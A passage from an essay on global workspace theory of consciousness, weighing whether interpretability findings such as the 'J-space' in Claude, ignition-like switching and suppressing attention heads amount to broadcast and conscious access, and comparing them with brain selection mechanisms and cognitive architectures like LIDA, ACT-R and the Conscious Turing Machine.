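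### Is everything in the residual stream broadcast?

One could object that any result written to the residual stream is already broadcast, since every later layer reads from it. According to Elhage and colleagues, information also stays there unless a later layer deletes it.

However, a component can read from the stream without using everything in it. In GPT-2 Small, the stream at each position is a list of 768 numbers, but a head reduces these to 64 whenever it calculates a query, key or value. Many differences in the stream therefore have no effect on that head. Two components can also write to separate parts of the stream and never interact.

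Merullo and colleagues, for example, divided one inhibition head into 64 components and found that one matched what a particular name mover reads far better than the rest, at five standard deviations above average. The signal is in the shared stream, but it works more like a message to particular recipients. Other components may also use it, since Merullo and colleagues examined only some of the possible connections, and the same mechanism helps with several tasks that involve retrieving items from a text. In every case they tested, though, its effect was to change which item a later head copied.

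A defender of the objection could reply that broadcast only requires information to be available, since brain areas do not all use every conscious content either. This is fair, but it makes the standard very easy to meet. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) discusses a network with two outer neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace, which meets the theory's functional criteria when these are stated loosely. If broadcast requires only a shared channel, it no longer distinguishes a workspace from almost any network with connected parts.

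The objection also leaves out selection, since a residual stream carries the outputs of many components at once. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The model adds the components' outputs together, with no rule that admits one and excludes the rest, and they may overlap or interfere.

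The J-space, the candidate workspace in Claude, provides evidence that some information in the stream is treated differently. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly feedforward blocks respond to different directions in the stream, taking the response to a random direction as 1. In the middle layers, the response to J-space directions rose to about 10, while the response to the directions that individual neurons write to stayed near 1. We would not expect such a large difference if everything in the stream were broadcast equally.

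A block can respond strongly to information without using it well, and later layers may use information even when the measured response to it is near 1. Gurnee and colleagues also tested each direction separately, whereas a real stream contains many signals at once. Even so, the result suggests that writing something to the residual stream is not enough to broadcast it. A better test is to change one piece of content in the stream and see how many kinds of computation change with it.

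## The J-space: a candidate workspace in a language model

Gurnee and colleagues tested for broadcast in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with prompts asking for France's capital, main language or continent. They replaced the model's internal representation of France with its representation of China, without changing the prompts. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Since the same replacement worked for all three questions, three different computations were apparently using the same representation.

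The researchers then tried sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer switched to fit the new item in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the replacement. At normal strength, the replacement worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. Most failures occurred when the original item was only weakly present in the J-space, the set of representations that the model is poised to put into words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in a form that the researchers' method, the Jacobian lens, doesn't detect.

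### How the lens works

At the end of a transformer, a fixed matrix W_U turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token. Applying W_U to an earlier layer's vector shows which tokens it resembles, but the results are often meaningless because earlier layers encode information in different directions. The Jacobian lens translates the earlier vector into the form the last layer uses before applying W_U.

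Gurnee and colleagues derive this translation from the effects of small changes. A slight change to one number in the vector h at layer ℓ and position t alters the final vectors at that position and at later ones. A Jacobian is a table of all these effects, with one entry for every pairing of an earlier number with a final one. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 passages of text:

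J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over all t, all t′ ≥ t and all passages

The lens is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where norm is the rescaling that the model normally applies before it calculates its scores. The result ranks every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the vector tends to make the model say it, either immediately or later.

The averaging matters because the same representation has different effects in different prompts. Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and it represents a spider before answering. Suppose that strengthening this representation raises the score of "8" by 6 and the score of "spider" by 1 in this prompt, while in each of nine other prompts it raises "spider" by 2 and has no effect on "8". Based on the first prompt alone, the lens would label the representation "8". Over all ten, the average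 effect is 1.9 on "spider" and 0.6 on "8", so the lens labels it "spider". These numbers are invented, but the real lens shows "spider" in the middle layers for this prompt, and replacing the spider representation with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

The lens gives every token its own direction at each layer. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough directions could produce almost any vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count a vector as part of the J-space only if it is a sum of positive amounts of a few directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space is thus a set of patterns in the residual stream, not a separate component of the model.

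The researchers number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth. The candidate workspace runs from about layer 38 to about layer 92. Before this band, the lens mostly gives noise, and after it, the lens gives the word the model is about to write.

### What depends on the J-space

The J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variance in the residual stream at any layer, but it has a disproportionate effect on the model's output. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues split each item's representation into a J-space part, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping in another item's J-space part put that item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder instead, scaled to the same size, did so in 5 per cent, and in none when the researchers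 also kept the new item from re-entering the J-space.

Other tasks do not need the J-space even when they use the same information. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French and chose Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish.

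The model also tracks the number of characters in a line to break lines in the right place. This count enters the J-space only when a question requires it. When the researchers changed the count in the J-space, the model's answer about the line's length changed from 46 to 65, but the line breaks stayed where they were.

To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed its ten strongest directions at every token position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this across enough layers, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell almost to zero. The model could still judge whether a review was positive, recognise grammatical sentences and pick out an answer from a passage. It also did better on maths problems when it could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate steps.

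The model's scores on a demanding multiple-choice exam barely changed, so it is unlikely that other tasks suffered only because harder tasks break more easily under any kind of damage. But the division between flexible and automatic tasks is not clean, because the model also got noticeably worse at trivia questions, many of which need only one fact from memory. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space.

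The evidence for broadcast comes from the model's weights as well as its answers. Feedforward blocks amplify J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones, and some attention heads seem to specialise in copying J-space content from one token position to another. To test these heads, the researchers told the model that someone might have planted a thought in its activations, and planted one, such as "lightning", while it read the user's message. The model named the planted concept in at most 54 per cent of trials. Disabling the 1 per cent of heads that best relayed J-space content reduced this to 9 per cent, while disabling as many randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

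The relaying heads therefore matter for this kind of report. They affected ordinary writing much less, changing the most likely next word at 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. But detecting a planted thought requires information to travel from the user's message to the model's reply, so the experiment tests only that route. The evidence for many recipients comes from the feedforward blocks and the questions about France.

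### One topic at a time

About 25 J-space directions are active at a typical position in the workspace band. This is a lot for a store meant to admit one content at a time. Dehaene and Naccache contrast it with the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, but they suspect that many of the directions describe different aspects of the same thing.

Gurnee and colleagues' experiments with word lists support this. The model read 80 words separated by commas, and at each comma the researchers checked which of them were in the lens's top 25 at any layer in the band. When the words were unrelated, about six of those already read were in the top 25 somewhere in the band, however long the list became, but only one or two were there at any single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the model had read the first few, including animals it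 had not read yet. The model was probably representing the category through the names of its members, so many active directions could represent a single idea.

A new category quickly displaced the old one. After eight animals, one colour word was enough for colours to dominate. In lists of four 20-word blocks, each category stayed until its block ended and mostly disappeared within a few words of the next block. Since animals could remain for 20 words, they disappeared because a new topic arrived and not merely because time had passed.

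This resembles competition for a limited store, but part of the resemblance comes from how it was measured. A top 25 has only 25 places, so colours can push animals out of the ranking without weakening the animal directions. The limit of six unrelated words is more convincing evidence, because the ranking had room for more. Researchers could test whether colours actually suppress animals by keeping colours out of the J-space and seeing whether the animals stay.

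Later attention heads can still retrieve a displaced word from earlier token positions, because each position has its own J-space. The brain's workspace has no such perfect record of displaced contents.

Dehaene and Naccache wanted to test competition more directly by having the model hold two contents at once. If the J-space has the same kind of bottleneck as the human workspace, one content should interfere with the other, as the tone delayed people's responses to the letter in Marti and colleagues' experiment. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on two other things.

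Two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, interfered very little. When one was active at a token, the other was also active 46 per cent of the time, close to the 53 per cent expected if they had no effect on each other. A concept and a sum interfered more. When the model had to think about citrus fruits and work out 3² − 2, the two shared a token only 9 per cent of the time, compared with an expected 29 per cent. The answer to the sum appeared prominently somewhere in the copied sentence in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the model had only the sum.

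A calculation seems to keep other content out of the tokens it occupies, but the overall effect is modest. The model can put the fruit at one token and the sum at another, a little like taking turns. These results do not show that one task has to wait for the other to finish, as the letter task had to wait for the tone task.

### Choosing between two countries

Dehaene and Naccache wrote in their first draft that ignition, the abrupt change said to mark content entering the workspace, "remains to be fully demonstrated" in the J-space. They proposed showing the same picture at different contrasts to a model that accepts images. If ignition occurs, J-space activity should switch on abruptly at some contrast, while activity in earlier layers should increase steadily. At the threshold contrast, the J-space should respond fully on some runs and hardly at all on others.

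Gurnee and colleagues then ran a related test with words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, they replaced the country's input vector with a blend:

(1 − α) × e_B + α × e_A

Here e_A and e_B are the vectors for two countries, and α sets the proportion of A. The experiment used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, it measured how far the activity had moved from its state for pure B (0) to its state for pure A (1).

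In the early layers this measure rose roughly in proportion to α, so an even blend gave about 0.5. From around layer 38, where the workspace band begins, the activity stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other as α increased. For the most ambiguous blends, most individual sentences had settled near 0 or 1 by the middle layers, with few in between. Sergent and colleagues had looked for the same two-peaked pattern in people's responses to sounds near the threshold of hearing.

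### Why a sharp switch is not enough

The experiment shows one interpretation winning over another, which any winner-take-all circuit can do. In the visual cortex of an anaesthetised cat, the response to stronger stripes suppresses the response to fainter ones, and few people would say that the stronger stripes have entered a global workspace.

Repeated amplification can produce an equally sharp switch without any shared store. Suppose the activity's position between B and A is

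1 / (1 + exp(−g × (2α − 1)))

where g is how much the layers so far have amplified the difference between the two countries. The position goes from 0.1 to 0.9 as α changes by about 2.2/g. If g is 2.2, this takes the whole range of α from 0 to 1. If each of the next ten layers multiplies g by 1.3, g reaches about 30, and the same change needs a shift in α of only 0.07. The formula says nothing about how many other systems receive the result.

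If ignition marks entry into the J-space specifically, the J-space should switch sharply while the rest of the activity changes more gradually. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much α had to change to move each from 10 to 90 per cent of the way between countries. Both transitions became much sharper between about layers 21 and 42, but the J-space transition was somewhat sharper throughout and reached its sharpest point earlier. Halfway through the model, the J-space part had settled on one country in most sentences, while the rest was often still near the middle and settled in later layers.

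This would be expected if the J-space settles on one country first and the rest of the model follows. But information stays in the residual stream unless a layer removes it, so the rest might also appear less settled because it still contains the original blend. In that case, both parts could be following a selection made by some other process. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by holding the J-space at an even mixture of the two countries and checking whether the remaining activity still settled on one.

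The timing is another difficulty, because much of the sharpening happens between layers 21 and 38, before the workspace band begins. Part of the contest may therefore be over before either country enters the workspace, much as early visual cortex seems to prepare the candidates in binocular rivalry. The lens may also miss workspace content in those layers, a possibility Gurnee and colleagues do not rule out.

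The blend also differs from the test that Dehaene and Naccache proposed. It changes which country the input favours but keeps the total strength of the country signal constant, so there is always a country to represent. Fainter pictures or sounds test whether a content enters the workspace at all. In Sergent and colleagues' experiment, the same sound could also produce a strong response on one trial and a weak one on the next. A transformer computes essentially the same activity each time it processes the same input, so the two peaks in Gurnee and colleagues' results come from differences between sentences. Some sentences may suit France slightly better than others.

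Dehaene and Naccache updated their commentary after seeing these results. They now describe the J-space as capacity-limited and accept that it quickly settles on one possibility, but say it is unclear whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

### Looking for ignition in other models

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, looked for ignition in 12 smaller language models without using the J-space. At each layer, Rahbar trained a simple classifier to extract some information from the model's activity, such as whether a sentence was grammatical. The classifiers' accuracy across layers ℓ was then fitted with an S-shaped curve:

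accuracy = lowest + (highest − lowest) / (1 + exp(−β × (ℓ − ℓ₀)))

The curve is centred on layer ℓ₀, and β measures how steeply accuracy rises there. The average β was 130 for ordinary transformers and 69 for Mamba, a type of language model without attention heads. The average for real tasks was 113, but it fell to 12 when Rahbar shuffled the correct answers, so the classifiers alone don't explain the steepness.

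Rahbar argues that attention produces sharper transitions by letting information spread globally. But by the study's formula, a transition is 4.39/β layers wide, which is about 0.03 layers for transformers and 0.06 for Mamba. A model computes nothing between layers, so a difference this small is hard to interpret. Nearly a quarter of the fits also reached the maximum β of 300, although the difference remained when Rahbar excluded them.

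The predictions that depended most directly on workspace theory failed. Neither hiding fewer input words nor using a larger model reliably made the transition steeper. The study also did not test competition between contents. It shows that some information becomes easy to extract over a short stretch of layers, which could happen whenever a layer computes something useful. Rahbar cautions that depth is an imperfect substitute for time, so the results concern the structure of a model's processing and not ignition over time in a brain.

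### How a question selects an object

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang studied rival contents by extending the Jacobian lens to Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images. They showed it 100 scenes and asked about three visible objects in each, one at a time, identifying each object by its colour or position without naming it. They counted selection as successful if the requested object's name ranked above the other two for all three questions at the same layer.

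The success rate was close to zero in the early language layers and rose sharply in the layers that Huang and Wang identify as the workspace. The rate rose much less when they asked the same questions about a plain grey image, so the model was not just inferring the object from the wording.

The same picture can therefore give different contents an advantage, depending on the task. This resembles biased competition in the visual cortex. However, the researchers took their measurements just before the model named the object, so the ranking could partly reflect preparation to answer. An example with a blue cup and a yellow book suggests that this is not the full explanation. A question about the cup made "blue" easier to detect than "yellow" across much of the workspace, although it did not ask for a colour.

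Huang and Wang also tested whether the model uses these contents. They showed it a Canadian flag, asked for the country's capital and replaced the model's internal representation of Canada with that of Australia. In a set of such tests, changing only the directions for different forms of the country's name redirected fewer than half of the answers. Changing five directions chosen to capture as much as possible of the model's representation of each country redirected nearly all of them. Later layers thus seem to use richer content than a single word.

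Selection also appeared later in training than the contents. When Huang and Wang trained a model to connect pictures with language, the lens could detect objects early, but the model reliably selected the one relevant to the question only later. In the Pythia models, heads that copied a name also developed before the head that suppressed it. Making contents available and choosing between them may therefore depend on different mechanisms.

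### What the J-space lacks

Gurnee and colleagues have not found the mechanism that lets content into the J-space. They know that a question can bring in information the model would otherwise use automatically, such as the length of a line, but they don't know which components do this. Until that mechanism is known, it is difficult to say whether contents compete for entry or another process has already chosen between them.

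The J-space has no recurrence within a single pass through the model. In Dehaene and colleagues' 1998 simulation, the workspace strengthened its own contents by sending signals back to the processors that fed it. A transformer's later layers cannot send signals back to its earlier ones at the same token position. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a stack of layers can imitate a recurrent network for a limited number of steps, and that the model can read back the words it has written. Dehaene and Naccache accept that both features narrow the gap with the brain, but still regard the lack of self-sustaining activity as a key difference.

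The researchers also did not find clearly separate modules outside the J-space, like the specialised systems that global workspace theory assumes. If the model has no such modules, its J-space might be a common format for information that was never isolated.

Dehaene and Naccache still call the finding a landmark. They think the J-space provides global availability, one of their two requirements for a conscious machine, but they see only preliminary signs of the other, self-monitoring. Their judgement carries weight because they helped develop the neuronal theory, but it is not fully independent of the research. They corresponded with the Anthropic team before the paper was final, and some experiments followed from their suggestions.

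### Comparing the J-space with suppressing heads

The five questions separate the J-space from the heads in GPT-2 Small that suppress words or steer other heads away from a name:

| Question | J-space | Suppressing heads |
|---|---|---|
| What competes? | Concepts and topics of many kinds | Possible next words, or names in different positions |
| Content or permission? | Content | A lower score for one word, or a signal about which name to avoid |
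| Who receives it? | Many feedforward blocks and attention heads | Mainly the output scores, or a few later heads |
| Can they use it flexibly? | Yes, to answer different kinds of question | Hardly at all |
| Does it run without awareness? | No independent measure | No independent measure |

The table omits the sharpness of the contest because it does not separate the two. A suppressing head can turn a likely word into an unlikely one just as decisively as the middle layers choose between two countries. The clearest difference is how later components use the result. Replacing France with China changed answers about capitals, languages and continents, whereas changing an inhibition head's signal affected only which item a later head copied.

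The two kinds of mechanism may also work together. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip to Paris, and asked it to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the France direction from the first part of the workspace band barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude say "France" about five times as often when asked for a different country. Removing some other country's direction instead had a much smaller effect.

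The model thus seems to need "France" in its J-space to avoid outputting it. Unlike copy suppression in GPT-2 Small, this suppression depended on an instruction. Some later component must combine "France" with the instruction to avoid it, but the experiment did not identify which.

The question about awareness is harder to apply here because Gurnee and colleagues selected J-space representations that the model could put into words, so a contest whose outcome appears there is reportable almost by definition. The closest parallel to a hidden arrow is the count of characters in a line, which affects where the model breaks the line without entering the J-space, but the count doesn't compete with another representation. A better parallel would be a blend of two countries' representations that is too weak to bring either country into the J-space but still changes what the model writes next.

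## Which features could draw the line

Language models have no equivalent of the masked-arrow and anaesthesia tests of awareness, so a criterion for both brains and machines has to rely on something other than awareness.

We cannot use awareness to decide whether a machine holds a competition for conscious access, because we would first have to know whether the machine was aware of its competition, which is what we wanted to find out. This problem remains even if people's lack of awareness is the right reason to exclude the basal ganglia.

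The same circularity can enter through the definition of the workspace. In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a speaker who wants to impress colleagues. This goal may affect the speaker's words, expressions and mood throughout a talk without the speaker constantly thinking about it. A workspace theorist could say that the goal has wide influence but stays outside the workspace. The theorist then has to explain what keeps it out, and answering that it is unconscious would be circular. It would be better to answer that the speaker cannot introspect on the goal, but Schwitzgebel points out that this turns the theory into a higher-order theory, a rival kind of theory in which a state is conscious because the mind represents itself as being in that state.

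A functional answer would describe what the goal can and cannot do. Perhaps, while it stays in the background, it pushes words and expressions in a set direction but cannot be used in new reasoning. Researchers could test this in a person or a machine.

Human cases are still useful for checking a functional criterion. The check isn't circular if the criterion makes no reference to awareness and researchers measure awareness separately, because the criterion could then fail to match the measurements. *From cacophony to hierarchy* checks its method for assessing AI consciousness against a human, which should score high, and a thermostat, which should score low. These easy cases can reveal a gross error but do little to settle the hard ones. For current language models, the method's illustrative probabilities of consciousness range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions.

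A feature that tracks consciousness in adults may also fail to track it elsewhere. The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots* argues that finding a "global effect", a brain response to a break in an overall pattern of sounds, in an AI system would be little or no evidence of consciousness. To serve as a criterion, a feature therefore needs to correlate with access, and there needs to be a reason why it matters for access.

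### Seven candidates

A feature is sufficient to exclude a competition if no competition for access could have it. It is necessary for exclusion if every excluded competition has it. Counterexamples can defeat either claim:

| Feature | Competition for access that has it | Excluded competition that lacks it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses inhibition | Rival patterns in the 1998 workspace model | Expert routing, which ranks scores | Neither |
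| Local position | Probably rivalry between whole patterns in visual cortex | Selection in the basal ganglia | Suggestive |
| No serial bottleneck | None known in brains | Selection of one movement at a time | Suggestive |
| Narrow output | None | Competition in V1 | Sufficient |
| Permission instead of content | None | Competition in V1 | Sufficient, with a qualification |
| Inflexible use | None | None clear | Sufficient, perhaps necessary |
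| Brief activity | Possible in a fast machine | Some long-lasting unconscious processing | Suggestive |

Location in the brain is a poor criterion partly because brains vary. In *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) show a scan of a person who lived a normal life with a greatly reduced brain volume. They argue that a theory that names a brain region must also explain which property of the region matters, since another system might have that property without the region. A machine has no prefrontal cortex, so a rule based on brain location would exclude every machine regardless of what it does.

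The serial bottleneck looks more promising, since the tone and the letter in Marti and colleagues' experiment seemed to compete to pass through one. But the philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) that brains may need a bottleneck only because too much information would overload their systems. A machine with more capacity might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems at once. Its contents would not have to exclude one another, so they could gain access without competing for it. The lack of a bottleneck is therefore good evidence that contents do not compete for access, but weak evidence that none has gained it.

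A bottleneck is not enough for conscious access either. *A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) cites the argument that specialised systems need fewer connections to share information through a small workspace than through links between every pair. Redgrave and colleagues made the same kind of argument for a central switch that selects actions. If saving connections can justify both a workspace and an action selector, we can't use it to distinguish them.

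Narrow output rules out conscious access, provided that the recipient does not pass the result on. If a result affects only one movement, a person can't report it or reason about it. Wide output is much weaker evidence for conscious access. Doerig and colleagues note that the immune system and the autonomic nervous system could also count as broadcasting, although workspace theorists do not consider them conscious. Adrenaline, for example, reaches the heart, the lungs and the gut, but each responds in its own fairly fixed way.

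Whether a signal is permission or content depends on how the recipient uses it. In a selector with 1,000 channels, one open at a time, the identity of the open channel carries up to log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. For the five behaviours of the robot described earlier, it carries up to 2.3 bits. If other systems could read which channel was open and use that information in various ways, the "permission" would be content for them. The output of the basal ganglia counts as permission because, as far as anyone knows, its targets respond only to the release from inhibition. The feature therefore excludes a signal that works only as a gate, and researchers have to show that it does so for each recipient.

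### Flexible use and lasting activity

Inflexible use is the strongest candidate, partly because flexible use is already part of what conscious access means. Almost by definition, a result that always triggers the same response cannot be consciously accessed. The criterion is still informative because researchers can measure flexibility without asking about awareness, then check whether the two occur together.

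Flexible use of information may not be a reliable sign of awareness. Doerig and colleagues cite evidence that people can process the meaning of words they do not consciously see, and that chess experts can analyse positions without being aware of them. Schwitzgebel reports an argument by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau that unseen stimuli sometimes influence so many cognitive processes that unconscious content must be able to occupy the workspace.

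A workspace theorist can reply that these effects come from different experiments, each with its own instructions and usually with practice. A hidden word might affect reading in one experiment, and a different hidden word might affect a button press in another, even if neither word was available for both uses. A stronger test would show people a single hidden stimulus and only afterwards tell them which of several unpractised tasks to use it for. If they succeeded at most of the tasks but could not say what the stimulus was, they would have flexible control without report, and the functional notion of access would no longer describe a single capacity.

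Duration is easier to measure than flexibility, and some accounts do require it. *A Case for AI Consciousness* includes the capacity to maintain information over time among the conditions it collects. This makes sense for reasoning, because each step needs the result of the one before. But unconscious processing can also last. According to Doerig and colleagues, the brain can combine visual features unconsciously for up to about 450 milliseconds. And when one mask hides a target, a second mask can make the target visible again, so the first cannot have erased it.

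How long the activity must last also depends on how fast the systems receiving it work. A person needs a substantial fraction of a second to start answering a question, whereas a computer could use a result in several calculations within a millisecond. Brief activity is therefore a reasonable warning sign in a brain, but no fixed duration would work as a test for machines.

### What an action selector would satisfy

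In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew four indicators from workspace theory for judging AI systems. Their later article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), presents such indicators as evidence that should raise or lower our confidence, which is a more cautious use than a pass-or-fail test. The robot's action selector meets some of them:

| Indicator | Does the selector meet it? |
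|---|---|
| Several specialised systems that can work in parallel | Yes, if its five behaviours count as such systems |
| A limited-capacity workspace, with a bottleneck and selective attention | Partly, because it selects but does not hold the selected content |
| Global broadcast, which makes workspace content available to all the systems | No, because each behaviour receives only its own gate |
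| Attention that depends on the system's state, so that the workspace can query the systems in succession | Partly, because saliences change with the robot's state, but no workspace sends queries |

The lack of a broadcast matters most, because the fourth indicator builds on broadcast. The selector can produce a long sequence of actions, but it doesn't pass one behaviour's calculations to the others. When the robot picks up a cylinder, the other behaviours can detect the change with their own sensors.

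The indicator requires a route by which the systems share the content itself, not just the effects of the selected action. If effects that reach other systems through the outside world counted as broadcast, a thermostat that heats a room would be broadcasting its state to everyone who feels warmer.

The result would change if the selector controlled a memory store, as the basal ganglia do in O'Reilly and Frank's model. The combined system would have a store of limited capacity and a mechanism that controls entry. If many different systems could read the store, the combined system could meet all four indicators, even though the selector still sent out only permissions. The indicators apply to whole systems, so a selector that doesn't meet them on its own may still be part of a system that does.

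A diagram of the connections cannot show whether broadcast takes place. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) reports a trained model that barely used the broadcast built into its design. The paper also points out that researchers usually evaluate trained workspace models by measuring performance, removing the shared channel or testing transfer to other tasks. These tests can show that a model depends on the channel, but not what the channel carries.

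The paper's own model allows a more direct test because the broadcast is the only route between its modules, so changing the broadcast content changes exactly the information researchers intend to change. In a language model, a candidate workspace shares the residual stream with everything else, so the same information may reach a later layer by another route. A failed intervention is therefore weaker evidence against broadcast in a language model than in a purpose-built system.

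### Two contests in one design

It is hard to say where competition for access ends and competition for action begins in the brain, but engineers building a model have to decide. Stan Franklin and colleagues based LIDA, a computer model of how a whole mind might work, on Baars's theory and gave it two separate competitions.

Suppose a LIDA agent in a kitchen detects a ringing phone and a pot boiling over. Small processes called attention codelets gather related information into coalitions, which compete for the workspace. If the coalition about the pot wins, LIDA broadcasts its content throughout the system. Procedural memory then supplies suitable actions, such as turning down the heat or lifting the lid. These actions also compete, and the winner goes to the part of the system that carries out movements. Franklin and colleagues estimate that the whole cycle takes about a third of a second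 in people.

Both contests have rivals and a single winner, but their results reach different systems. Many systems receive the content about the pot and can learn from it, remember it or propose actions based on it, while the chosen action goes only to the systems that carry it out. LIDA shows that a design can separate the two stages, and that a contest for action can depend on a broadcast without producing one, but it does not prove that brains have two such stages.

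ACT-R, which John Anderson and colleagues developed to model human thinking and reaction times, puts its bottleneck elsewhere. It has specialised modules for functions such as vision, memory and hand movements, each with a buffer that holds one item. A central module contains if-then rules, such as "if the goal is to add two numbers, look up their sum in memory". Several rules may match the buffers' current contents, but only one can fire at a time, and each takes about 50 milliseconds. The module favours the rules with the highest expected usefulness, and it learns that usefulness from rewards, using an equation of the same form as the one in the gambling experiment with hidden symbols.

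Anderson and colleagues map ACT-R's procedural module to the basal ganglia and the thalamus. In their account, the striatum recognises which rules match, the pallidum selects one and the thalamus helps carry it out. On this view, the basal ganglia have a serial bottleneck and influence every kind of thought, as a workspace does, so neither feature can distinguish the two. But the basal ganglia select a rule, while the items that the rule works on are in the buffers.

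ACT-R also raises a difficulty for the permission account. Many of its rules copy an item from one buffer to another, and in 2010 Andrea Stocco, Christian Lebiere and Anderson proposed that the basal ganglia route information between cortical areas in this way. If the information itself passed through the basal ganglia, their output would contain content. That content would still go only where the current rule sends it, so it would not be broadcast, but the contrast with the workspace would be smaller than the results from rats with a silenced substantia nigra suggest.

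In the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model by the computer scientists Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum, local contests lead directly to a broadcast. More than ten million processors each submit a piece of information, called a chunk, with a number for its intensity. The chunks compete in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, and the final winner enters a short-term memory that holds one chunk. The machine then broadcasts it to every processor.

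In one version, a chunk's chance of winning each match is its share of the two chunks' combined intensity, and the winner carries that combined intensity into the next round. Suppose four chunks have intensities of 6, 2, 3 and 1. The first beats the second with probability 6/8 and enters the final with an intensity of 8. The winner of the other match has 4, so the first chunk's chance in the final is 8/12. Its overall chance is 6/8 × 8/12, or one half, which is also its share of the total intensity. If it had met the third chunk first, its chance would be 6/9 × 9/12, again one half. The arrangement of the matches therefore gives no processor an advantage.

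Each match in this tournament is as local as a contest between neighbouring neurons and follows the same rule as the final, but only the winner of the final is broadcast. A local contest can therefore be a stage of the competition for access even though winning it does not bring access. Rivalry between the eyes may similarly prepare candidates for a later selection. Blum and Blum define the machine's conscious awareness as all its processors receiving the broadcast, so the model illustrates the theory but cannot test whether broadcast produces experience.

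### How many recipients make a broadcast global?

The Conscious Turing Machine broadcasts to ten million processors. The basic definition of broadcast does not require that many, so workspace theory is open to an objection about size.

Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, object that many theories of consciousness would apply to networks that hardly anyone believes are conscious. They need only seven neurons (three inputs, three competitors and one that controls vigilance) to build a winner-take-all system of the kind some theories describe. Such a network can learn and briefly hold information. Doerig and colleagues extend the objection to workspace theory, using the kind of toy workspace with two outer neurons mentioned earlier.

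Adding neurons does not solve the problem. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its two neighbours, and see no reason to think this a better candidate for consciousness than a line of three. Requiring attention also helps little, because a second small group of neurons can bias the competition with one extra input.

Complexity may not draw the line either. Herzog and colleagues describe three neurons that settle one binary choice by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, the next in 50, the next in 25, and so on. However many choices they make, the total time stays below 200 milliseconds, so the group can have any number of joint states. Real neurons could not keep halving the time they need, so the example counts only against mathematical definitions of complexity.

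The objection also applies within large systems. Doerig and colleagues argue that if a handful of neurons can form a workspace, a human brain contains billions of workspaces. Proponents of the theory then need to explain why a person seems to have one stream of consciousness.

A theorist could accept that tiny networks are slightly conscious, but that leaves the problem of the billions of workspaces in one brain. Setting a minimum number of recipients would avoid this, but a minimum of 50 would exclude a system with 49 for no obvious reason. The minimum need not be exact, since many useful categories have vague boundaries. A more serious problem is that researchers have no independent evidence about awareness in small networks, so they cannot locate the boundary even roughly.

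For conscious access, a better reply uses the functional definition. The seven-neuron network cannot report, reason or control an action flexibly, so its winning signal cannot be available for those purposes. The same is true of the billions of small circuits in a brain, unless their results reach systems that can do these things. The relevant measure is the range of uses those receiving systems can make of a content. Researchers can estimate this range with replacement tests like the one that swapped France for China. By this measure, the small network scores close to zero, the J-space scores moderately and a person scores far higher.

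This makes "global" a matter of degree, which is compatible with ignition. A content could enter a workspace all at once even if the number of systems able to use it varied from one species or machine to another.

The reply is much weaker as an account of subjective experience. Schwitzgebel discusses a 2017 proposal by Stanislas Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider for a car with input and output modules, a memory and a central hub that shares information among them. According to the simplest version of workspace theory, that car would be conscious. Anyone who doubts this has to add something to the theory, and a longer list of uses may not remove the doubt. Schwitzgebel argues that evidence from humans and other vertebrates cannot settle the matter, because it does not show that every possible conscious system must work the way they do.

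### Consciousness in selection for action

Some theories reject any line that excludes action selection. In the 1950s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and the neurophysiologist Herbert Jasper proposed that consciousness depends on a "centrencephalic" system in the upper brainstem and nearby structures, which combines information from both halves of the cortex and uses it to guide action. Penfield operated on people with epilepsy while they were awake under local anaesthetic. Patients could lose particular abilities when he removed large areas of cortex, but they remained conscious. In absence seizures, by contrast, people briefly stop responding while abnormal rhythms appear on both sides of the brain at once. This suggested to Penfield and Jasper that the disturbance began in a central part of the brain.

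Neither observation is decisive. No patient lost the whole cortex, so the surgery shows that no single removed area is essential, which would also be the case if the workspace were spread over many areas. Later research on rats found that similar seizures can begin in a small area of cortex before spreading through its connections with the thalamus.

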